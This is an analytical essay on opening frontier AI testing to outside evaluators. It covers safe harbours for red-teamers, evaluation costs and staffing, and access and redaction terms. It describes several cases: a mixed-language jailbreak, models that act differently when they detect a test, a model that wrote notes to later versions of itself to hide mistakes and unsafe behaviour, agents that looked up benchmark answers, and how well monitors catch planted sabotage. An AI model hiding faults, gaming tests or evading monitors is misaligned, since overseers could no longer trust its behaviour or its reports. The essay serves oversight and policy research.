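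Supporters of approval can reply that this is an argument for a better law. A government could publish its thresholds, deadlines and reasons while classifying the hacking tasks, just as an exam board publishes the syllabus but keeps the questions secret. A court with security clearance could hear appeals.

Even a good statute needs an official whom people trust to use it. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The case concerns a company accused of helping to send restricted chips to China. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the inquiry has not established any wrongdoing. Still, anyone designing an approval system might prefer an independent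 commission whose members the president can't easily dismiss.

### Weak expertise and delay

Ball doubted that the administration could write a good safety standard soon, because he knew of nobody in it with frontier AI experience. He thought even a standard published the next day might be out of date by September. Officials without enough expertise may approve a dangerous model because they don't understand it. They may also refuse a safe one to avoid being blamed for a disaster, since the public will rarely notice the benefits they delay.

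Supporters could let licensed specialists do much of the technical work, as the FRONTIER Act would, and leave the final judgment to officials. This would help, although the 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on other people's checks.

Delay costs developers money. Ball points out that they recover much of the expense of training a model in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait uses up about a sixth of it. The loss would be smaller if officials reviewed the model while the company was preparing the launch, or if the same wait applied to its rivals. A deadline for the review would also limit the loss, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens when officials miss it. If the model can then launch, an overworked agency will approve models by default, but if it can't, officials can block a model by doing nothing.

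Ball also argues that developers learn from large-scale public use how to make models safe. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with very strict safeguards, and he thought Anthropic could have improved them quickly by watching how people used the model. A limited release provides some of this experience, but a small group of approved organisations won't behave like the general public.

### From a few executives to a few officials

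Government approval could move the decision from one small group to another. Under the June order, a single official, the director of the NSA, decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered. Officials don't profit from a launch the way executives do, and they answer to Congress and the courts. But they have their own interests, and a government that wants the best hacking tools for itself isn't a neutral judge of who else should have them.

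A government power to refuse release can add to the developer's own judgment rather than replace it. The developer could still hold back a model that the government would have allowed, so a launch would need two approvals. Suppose the developer would stop 70% of unsafe models and the government, judging independently, would stop 50%. Only 15% of unsafe models would get past both (0.3 × 0.5). If each would also wrongly stop 10% of safe models, together they would stop 19% (1 − 0.9²). A second approval is worth having if an unsafe release does much more harm than a delayed safe one, as it would for the catastrophes that most worry supporters. The benefit shrinks if officials see only the developer's evidence, because both will then tend to miss the same problems.

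The power to approve GPT-5.6's customers one by one was different from the power to refuse a release, because it also let officials choose which businesses got the most capable tools first. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a narrow group can use frontier AI, because that group will probably be those who are already powerful, including the federal government. A law could let officials refuse a release without letting them pick the customers.

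## The case for opening testing to many researchers

If both the developer and a government must approve a model's release, a few people still decide which dangers to test for. The same is true if only a few approved auditors may test it. Supporters of open testing argue that faults appear across more languages, professions and uses than any small group can cover. They would protect anyone who tests a released model in good faith, reports the faults and publishes the results.

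### Faults that a small group misses

A capable official tester can miss a serious fault, as happened with facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested the technology regularly for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this in 2019, after an outside study, Gender Shades, had found such differences in commercial systems. NIST found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use this case to argue for a wider range of auditors, including journalists, law firms and public interest groups. They think academics alone wouldn't be enough, because academics tend to choose questions that are new to their field.

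Outsiders have found similar gaps in language models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists research showing that safeguards fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove safeguards through a developer's own fine-tuning service.

Having more testers also makes it more likely that someone will find a particular fault. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding it, six testers have about a 6% chance, while 500 have a chance of more than 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). This assumes that the testers work independently; if all 500 copy their prompts from the same forum, they may do little better than one person.

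Supporters disagree about how open testing should be. Raji and colleagues want to train and accredit a broad group of auditors. Longpre and colleagues would protect anyone who follows the rules, whatever their credentials.

### From discovery to publication

A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Testers want one because, as of 2024, the main developers' terms of service prohibited much of their work, including attempts to get past safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how often this happened or why.

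To see how a safe harbour would work, imagine that Amina, a Somali-speaking security technician at a hospital in Minneapolis, asks a chatbot how someone could hack the hospital's infusion pumps. The chatbot refuses when she asks in English but gives detailed instructions when she mixes English and Somali. She tries 30 more prompts to find out how general the fault is.

Amina first needs legal protection. The developer could sue her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues propose wording under which the developer would promise not to bring either claim and waive any terms of service that her research broke. In return, Amina would have to stay within the systems open to testing, leave other people's data alone and report the fault promptly.

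If Amina and the developer disagreed about whether she had followed the rules, a court could decide afterwards. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge a researcher's good faith, so the company being tested could withdraw the protection. A developer also can't promise that prosecutors won't charge her. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research, but according to CyberScoop, the industry is still trying to build similar protection for research on AI flaws.

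Then the developer's monitoring system flags her prompts and suspends her account. A legal promise doesn't protect her from that, so Longpre and colleagues also propose a "technical safe harbour". The developer would have to explain the suspension, hear her appeal through a transparent process and restore the account if her research was legitimate. Alternatively, a university could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. That would spare many researchers a suspension, but Amina doesn't work at a university.

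With her account restored, Amina has to work out where to send her report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed. The team built a common form with six required fields. It accepts every kind of flaw, an approach that draws on Longpre's 2025 work.

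Amina first answers three yes-or-no questions. The fault she is reporting hasn't harmed anyone yet, a malicious person could use it, and it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even for a researcher to possess. Because the fault could be used maliciously, the form then shows her questions about misuse. She adds the model's version and whether she used the website or a direct connection. Developers need these details, but most forms have no specific questions about them.

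A researcher who finds the same fault in two rival companies' chatbots can report it to both at once. This matters because the 2026 survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it, so both developers now have a deadline. The first developer fixes the flaw in six weeks, and Amina repeats her prompts on the public version to check the fix, something AISI couldn't properly do with GPT-5.5. The second sends only an automatic reply. Amina can publish the flaw after 90 days, which gives the second developer a reason to act but can't force it to.

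She publishes a description of the fault and both companies' responses, but leaves out the prompts that worked. Hospitals using the second chatbot can now restrict it or complain.

Raji and colleagues point out that American accounting regulators keep certain defects in an audit firm's work confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to fix faults quickly, but it would also hide how many faults each developer had.

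### What developers offered in 2025 and 2026

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed "None found" for xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

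In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Brundage and colleagues, who favour professional auditing, also want developers to promise not to retaliate against independent researchers. They note that companies could make this promise by contract without waiting for a law.

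The largest companies have put more effort into programmes with narrower aims. The table draws on Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and on OpenAI's announcements of March and July 2026.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher access | Approved researchers working on topics Anthropic considers high priority | Usually $1,000 of free model use | No unreleased models; no exemption from the usage policy |
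| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Mainly biological threats; participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI safety bounty | The public | Rewards for hijacking AI agents, exposing proprietary information or evading account restrictions | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, up from $25,000 | A preset biology challenge; participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |

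None of these programmes clearly covers Amina, whose jailbreak has nothing to do with biology. OpenAI might still reward it, because it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions a verification programme that gives approved cybersecurity users adjusted safeguards. But if she used it, she might no longer be testing the safeguards that the public gets.

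Anthropic can exempt a researcher from its usage policy if one of its employees already works closely with the researcher and gets internal approval. This may be a sensible way to identify trustworthy people, but it favours those with connections. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a similar impression, that knowing OpenAI's staff helped researchers get into its programmes.

Anthropic's bounty has a non-disclosure agreement that stops participants from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Keeping a biological jailbreak secret is easy to defend while it still works, but after it is fixed, the restriction mainly prevents other researchers from learning from it and the public from finding out how often the safeguards fail.

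OpenAI's safety bounty also accepts attacks that hijack an agent with hidden text only if they work at least half the time. The rule probably saves staff from investigating flukes. But an attack that works only 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if it is tried on ten people (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### Dangerous findings may spread

A public account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Even a private report is risky if someone steals it.

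Supporters reply that criminals are already looking for these faults and ignore the terms of service, so the current rules mostly discourage honest testers. A safe harbour protects only testers who disclose responsibly. Reports made on the 2026 form aren't stored centrally by default, although each company that receives one must still keep it secure.

This reply is convincing for Amina's fault, because the developers can fix it and she can describe it without giving instructions. It is weaker for biology, where a successful test may itself produce dangerous information and an attacker could pose as a researcher. Vetted testers and a long period of secrecy make more sense there. But the risks in biology are a poor reason to impose the same restrictions on research into other problems, such as bad medical advice.

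### What public testing can't reach

Public testers can't examine a model that the public doesn't have. They couldn't have discovered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack, and they usually can't see how a developer trained its models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found in 2025 that companies still disclosed little about their training data. Public testing usually starts after the main release decision, though a limited release can give some outsiders an earlier look.

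Supporters can concede that evaluators with deep internal access are better placed to check training and internal deployment, since reports from the public can still help those evaluators decide where to look. Raji and colleagues cite a study of American nursing homes in which complaints predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They propose a national system for reporting harm from AI, which auditors could use to choose what to audit. For example, if 40 people reported faults like Amina's in different languages, an evaluator inside the company could check whether its staff had tested the safeguards only in English.

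### Too many poor reports

Anthropic's access programme sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and the company says it can't reply to applicants it rejects. An open reporting system could attract even more submissions, many of them mistaken or duplicated. Developers might overlook a serious report among hundreds of useless ones.

A good submission form can reduce the work of reviewing reports. If a developer received 2,000 reports a month and spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take about 667 hours, or roughly four full-time jobs. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a small company would find it much harder. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had rewarded 409 findings in its separate security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. So a large developer can handle a steady supply of useful reports, although the figure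 doesn't show how many bad ones its staff had to read.

It is also uncertain whether the common form will produce better reports. Security researchers tried early versions and helped fix confusing questions, but Longpre and colleagues left a comparison with existing systems for future work.

Some people may not use a reporting channel even when it is open to everyone. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain to their city about street conditions. If AI reporting works the same way, developers will hear mostly from confident, technically skilled people. They would have to seek out people like Amina to get the variety that supporters promise.

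### Testing without permission

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties when a developer publishes its model's weights. They can run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't stop a test by suspending an account. They can also examine the model's internals, retrain it to test whether its safeguards can be removed, and repeat an experiment on the same version a year later. Repeating an experiment may not be possible with a model offered only through the developer's service, because the developer can change or retire it.

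A licence may restrict what researchers do with published weights. Longpre and colleagues noted that people lost their right to use Meta's Llama 2 if they used its outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Published weights also don't include the filters and monitoring around a commercial service, so testing the weights alone doesn't show how well the whole product is protected. The developer may not have published the training data either.

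The strongest objection is that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If Amina's fault were in a downloadable model, the developer could publish a corrected version, but an attacker could keep the old one or retrain either version to remove its safeguards. Making research easier is a poor reason to take that risk with a model that could substantially help someone make a pathogen.

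Supporters of open testing don't have to support publishing every model's weights. Some faults affect many developers' models, so researchers can study these faults in a less dangerous downloadable model and then warn the companies whose weights are private. For models too dangerous to publish, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends secure systems that would let outsiders examine a model closely without exposing its developer's intellectual property. Researchers would still need the developer's permission to use such a system unless a law required the developer to grant access.

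## Whether cost and scarce expertise limit testing to a few

Giving more people permission to test frontier models would add few testers if hardly anyone outside the developers could afford to do it or knew how. The cost of testing and the expertise it requires would then keep the number of testers small.

Cost and scarce expertise partly limit who can test frontier models. Many university groups can afford to run an existing test, but building a new one that the best models can't already pass costs far more, and few people can carry out a long review inside a company. But developers also choose which outsiders to admit, and they hire many of the experts that outside evaluators would need.

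### What one evaluation costs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in computing, or less than $2 each. But other people had already written the tasks, and none of the benchmarks covered hacking.

Testing for a dangerous ability usually costs more, because someone has to write the tasks and find out how hard they are for people. Without human comparison runs, evaluators can't tell from a score of 57 out of 100 whether the model hacks at the level of a student or a professional.

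Suppose an outsider builds a new version of the hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks and gives each model ten attempts at every task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR valued skilled labour at $150 an hour in a recent cost comparison. The table uses that rate, and its other assumptions are illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | First model | Each later model |
|---|---|---|---|
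| Writing and checking tasks | 20 hours for each task | $300,000 | $0 |
| Human comparison runs | Three people per task, 8 hours each | $360,000 | $0 |
| Computing | 1,000 attempts at $20 each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reading the logs and judging the results | Two specialists for six 40-hour weeks | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Total | | $752,000 | $92,000 |

Computing makes up less than 3% of the first bill. Allowing ten attempts instead of one adds only $18,000, so a developer could hardly cite cost as the reason for the single attempt that produced the score of 57.

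In the last column, the cost per model is lower for evaluators that test many models. A newcomer that tests one model pays $752,000, while an evaluator that uses the same tasks on ten models pays an average of $158,000 per model. Testing would therefore tend to concentrate somewhat even if every developer gave all evaluators access to its models. Sharing the tasks would help newcomers, but a developer could train its next model on any tasks that became public.

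Saving money on the specialists would be risky. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. After paying for a large batch of runs, they also discovered that one of the agents they used had been given leaked data, and they had to discard its results. They found both problems by examining the logs, and a tester who looked only at the scores could easily have missed them.

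### Old models get cheaper to test, but new ones don't

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025, although they had too little data on coding to be sure the price fell there. But the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the newest models are larger and do much more reasoning before they answer.

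If these trends continued, the computing that costs $20,000 in the example would cost $2,000 to $4,000 a year later for a model no better than today's, and $60,000 to $360,000 for the new best model. At the upper end, computing would cost as much as all the human comparison runs.

Some tests are already far more expensive per attempt. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the reasoning test on which Google's Deep Think did so well. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $3 million. Gundlach and colleagues think such costs are shutting out academics and have helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their data, take over much of the work.

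Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with 50% success. To estimate it well, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

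METR could narrow that range with longer tasks, but it would have to pay people to attempt them. Having three people each attempt the same 66-hour task would cost $29,700 at $150 an hour. Fifty such tasks would cost almost $1.5 million, excluding the cost of writing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post of 20 November, that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

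In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. A larger and more varied sample would address this, but human comparison runs are already the most expensive item in the example.

### METR has money but wants more people

METR is much richer than it was a year ago. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of three areas of work in 2026. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times the total it had asked for. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives the same figure. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the figure shouldn't be read as an annual budget.

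In October 2024, a group of philanthropists committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and by August it had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that there weren't enough suitable people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of her interview with Business Insider, adds that governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help.

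In a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He thinks evaluators lack a viable business model.

I suspect both are right about different organisations. Donors know METR, while smaller groups operate on much less money. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, lists a grant of $500,000 to FAR.AI and one of $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force testing whether models manipulate people. Apart's grant would pay for about two of the later tests in the example, but little more than a quarter of the first.

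Smaller groups may find it easier to get money in future. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Only part of this money goes to evaluation.

A long review inside a company takes a lot of staff time. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had 11 weeks inside Anthropic to examine the company's August risk report. If all six METR employees there had worked on it full time, the review would have taken 66 person-weeks. Running similar reviews at OpenAI, Google and Meta at the same time would bring the total to 24 people, about two thirds of METR's staff, some of whom work on operations or policy.

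Shorter exercises can be productive too. METR reported in March 2026 that one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A shortage of staff may explain why few companies get an 11-week review, but it doesn't explain well why so few outsiders get even three weeks of access.

Developers add to the shortage by hiring experts who might otherwise work outside the companies. Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that several prominent economists and philosophers had left universities for AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in comparable subjects. Economists and philosophers don't generally run safety tests, but an evaluator recruiting engineers competes with the same employers.

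### Biology, nuclear weapons and hacking

Some tests require expertise that evaluators can't easily buy. Laboratory instructions can look convincing and still fail because they omit a detail that experienced scientists know from practice. Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen therefore requires biologists with the right laboratory experience. A trial with participants also requires a suitable laboratory, safe substitutes for the dangerous materials, and time. Even with Anthropic's support, the laboratory trial described earlier produced ambiguous results.

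Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is harder to open to more groups. Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret unless the government declassifies it, no matter who produced it. Testers without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct, and those with one may not be free to explain publicly why an answer is wrong. More money would not qualify an ordinary university group to do this testing.

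Many more people can test AI models for hacking risks, because companies routinely hire outsiders to attack ordinary software. The most skilled testers are still rare, and a few hours of their work can be more useful than weeks of work by novices, as AISI's quick jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests. U.S. officials have also classified the tests developed under the June order, so anyone helping with those tests presumably needs a security clearance. That restriction is a policy choice, and officials could let uncleared specialists work on less sensitive tests.

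Evaluators that handle secrets also have to protect them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. A five-person group with confidential access would need many of the same defences as a much larger one. This gives developers another reason to work with a few established evaluators, but it is a weak reason to keep small groups from running tests that use only a public model.

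### How often the same evaluators appear

METR has worked with more of the big developers than any other outside evaluator in the table below, because its frontier risk report covered four of them. It also evaluated two models before their release, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The table counts relationships that evaluators, developers or journalists made public in 2026.

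| Outside evaluator | Developers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 4 |
| British government testers | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| American government testers | Anthropic; OpenAI agreed to reviews | 2 |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 1 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | 1 |
| Redwood Research | OpenAI | 1 |
| Transluce | OpenAI | 1 |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | 1 |
| AVERI | Google | 1 |

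METR and the two governments account for 8 of the 14 relationships. METR is the only evaluator listed for Meta, so Meta's outside testing looks especially limited.

These are minimum figures, drawn from agreements, published reviews and news reports. A line-by-line count of the companies' system cards could add both evaluators and relationships, so a developer missing from a row didn't necessarily turn the evaluator away.

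Even a complete count of evaluators would not show how much their work differs. METR has close to an employee's access at Anthropic, while SecureBio carries out narrow reviews there, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The nine evaluators are also not all fully separate from one another, since METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders.

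The count also leaves out people who test a public model without being asked. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance rate on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which supports FAR.AI and has an interest in showing that its work matters. Still, it suggests that a small group can find a serious fault without working inside the company.

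### What might widen the field

Better software can remove much of the routine work. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared testing system, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running it could take several more weeks. Their system cut both to hours. An AI model also read the logs from four of the benchmarks.

AI agents may soon do more of the specialists' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. An evaluator that used a developer's agent to test the same developer's model would have to check whether the two had the same blind spots. Agents also can't replace the human comparison runs, because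 those runs measure people.

Falling prices for older models will mainly help research on faults that affect many models. They won't make it much easier to test a new frontier model before launch, because frontier models are getting more expensive to run.

Free access can help with those costs. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses a lot of free model time from them. Smaller groups usually get much less. Anthropic's typical research credit of $1,000 would cover 50 of the 1,000 attempts in the example.

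A developer's own researchers have far more model time than outsiders do. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI models a day in October, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An outsider who paid list prices to match the median for 230 working days a year would spend $552,000, more than METR's highest advertised salary. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so it could give outsiders a lot of model time for less than they would pay to buy it.

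Developers could probably give outside evaluators more free computing. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Giving outsiders a hundredth of that would take 0.06% of the total. But evaluators that rely on free access may hesitate to upset the companies that provide it.

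Public money can reduce that dependence. The EU's AI Office already pays METR for technical help, and Apart's task force is working for the same office. Governments could also pay for human comparison runs and share the results with qualified evaluators, so that newcomers don't have to repeat the largest expense. RAND (2024) promised to share the methods from its joint project with METR, partly to help newer organisations enter the field.

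Governments can hire experts and then fail to use them. If Ball's account of the stop-work order at CAISI is right, the United States already employed people who could test frontier models but stopped them from doing so.

### Telling scarcity from restriction

A developer could test how much access matters by giving it to more organisations. Suppose Anthropic offered METR's level of access to three other qualified organisations. If they couldn't find the staff, or spent months repeating METR's findings, the shortage of expertise would be real. If they soon found serious faults that METR had missed, restricted access would have been a large part of the problem. METR's three-week exercise makes the second result more plausible, but METR was already unusually experienced.

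Developers and evaluators could provide some evidence at lower cost by publishing a few figures. Developers could report how many qualified applicants they turn away for lack of places. Evaluators could report how long their vacancies stay open and how many working weeks they lose waiting for a model, a document or permission. Long vacancies would suggest a shortage of people, while many lost weeks would suggest that access was limiting the work.

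METR's hiring with its new money will also provide some evidence. If METR still has about 35 employees after another year of recruiting at high salaries, Barnes's explanation will look stronger. If its staff doubles, and the new hires don't simply come from Apollo, Redwood and other evaluators, the supply of people may be less fixed than she feared.

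## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Even an evaluator with enough money and staff depends on the developer for most of what it needs to see, and the developer usually has some control over what the evaluator can publish. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set terms for the evaluators they were admitting. The terms differ a good deal between the companies and from one evaluator to the next.

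### Questions, internals and records

The simplest kind of access, called black-box access, lets an evaluator question a model and read its answers. One successful attempt to find a fault, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard, can prove that the fault exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the evaluator may have asked the wrong question or the model may have detected the test and behaved well for that reason. Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

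Developers have given outsiders this kind of access for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to test areas such as deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work, and let them use their own methods.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. The evaluator can also retrain the model to see whether an ability it seemed to lack comes back, or find an internal signal that the model has recognised a test, suppress that signal and repeat the test. If the model then misbehaves, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. But researchers still can't interpret a model's internals reliably, so an evaluator who finds nothing may have looked for the wrong signal.

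An evaluator learns little about the company from either method, and needs records and conversations with staff for that. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are especially useful because employees probably didn't write them for an outside reviewer. A company can polish written answers before sending them, but in an interview the evaluator can ask follow-up questions immediately.

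A discovery by OpenAI shows why training records matter. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News. An outsider who could only question the finished model would probably not have thought to ask about them. White-box access might have revealed signs of concealment, but not how it began. With the training records, an outsider could read the notes, find the earliest one, and check whether the model had earned higher rewards for hiding mistakes. An engineer could then explain when the company noticed and what it changed.

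### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit what outside evaluators see and publish. A model's architecture, or internal design, can be very valuable to a rival, and a company can't take the information back once a rival has it. The stakes are rising because AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in stock market listings that could be very large, as Reuters reported in October.

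Developers also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Reuters learned of two precautions under discussion. Company employees could watch the evaluators work, or the companies could bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both precautions have drawbacks. An engineer may be less frank about a failed safeguard if a colleague is listening. The second precaution, if it applied to whole organisations, would let METR work inside only one company. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently didn't insist on this version. If it applied only to individuals, METR would still need a separate team for each developer, which would be difficult with so few qualified staff. It would also stop any one person from comparing two companies' safeguards side by side, which is one of the main advantages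 an outsider has over an employee.

Secrets could also leak from an evaluator's own computers. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects confidential information. Automated systems scan programs, escalate any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours, and prompt staff to confirm new logins. METR also has its security tested or audited at least once a year. Measures like these make a leak less likely, but a developer still has to trust the evaluator to follow them.

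The risk of misuse comes mostly from what the public can read, so it is a good reason to leave the method of an attack out of a published report but a weak reason to withhold it from a vetted evaluator. The evaluator can usually support its published conclusion by reporting how often a safeguard failed, without explaining how to make it fail.

### When the secret is the evidence

Protecting trade secrets is harder when they are also evidence of risk. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

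Architecture is the clearest case. OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, write out their working in a chain of thought. People or monitoring software can read it and may notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A new architecture could make this harder, for example by letting the model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. Tomek Korbak and two colleagues, safety researchers whom OpenAI has since fired, said they had warned the company about possible designs that would speed up progress but be harder to understand or control. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's research leaders agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to ensuring that models can still be monitored.

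Architecture is also the information developers most want to hide. Anthropic doesn't let METR see it because it considers architecture especially likely to leak. METR can still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it can't study the design to judge whether the next model's reasoning will still be readable.

### A true conclusion that nobody can check

An invented example shows how a redaction can damage a report without making anything in it false. Suppose a developer uses coding agents of two designs. The older design reasons in plain English, while a secret new one does part of its reasoning in a form people can't read. An evaluator tests the developer's monitor by planting 200 acts of sabotage in the agents' work. The monitor catches 156 of the 160 planted in the older agents' work (97.5%), but only 24 of the 40 planted in the new agents' work (60%).

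The new agents do only 5% of the work. If real sabotage were spread evenly across the work, the monitor would catch about 96% of it (0.95 × 97.5% + 0.05 × 60%). The evaluator concludes that the risk is currently low.

The developer accepts this conclusion but redacts everything about the new design, including the separate results and the 5%. The public learns that the monitor caught 180 of 200 acts of sabotage and that the evaluator considers the risk low. Both statements are true, but readers can't see that the conclusion depends on how little the developer uses the new agents. If those agents were doing half the work six months later, the monitor would miss about 21% of sabotage instead of 4%, and nobody outside the company would know that the report was out of date.

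The evaluator could prevent much of this damage by adding that its conclusion holds only while one type of agent does less than, say, a fifth of the work. This would reveal that the type exists but not how it works. A developer worried about its rivals might object even to revealing that it exists. So an evaluator needs both limits on what the developer can redact and the right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

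Something similar happened with METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, one of its central conclusions was that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk". Readers know what METR concluded and that parts of the report are missing, but they have to take the reasoning on trust.

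A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions of a report can partly make up for what the public cannot see. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Readers therefore do not have to rely on Anthropic alone for the claim that the redactions were reasonable.

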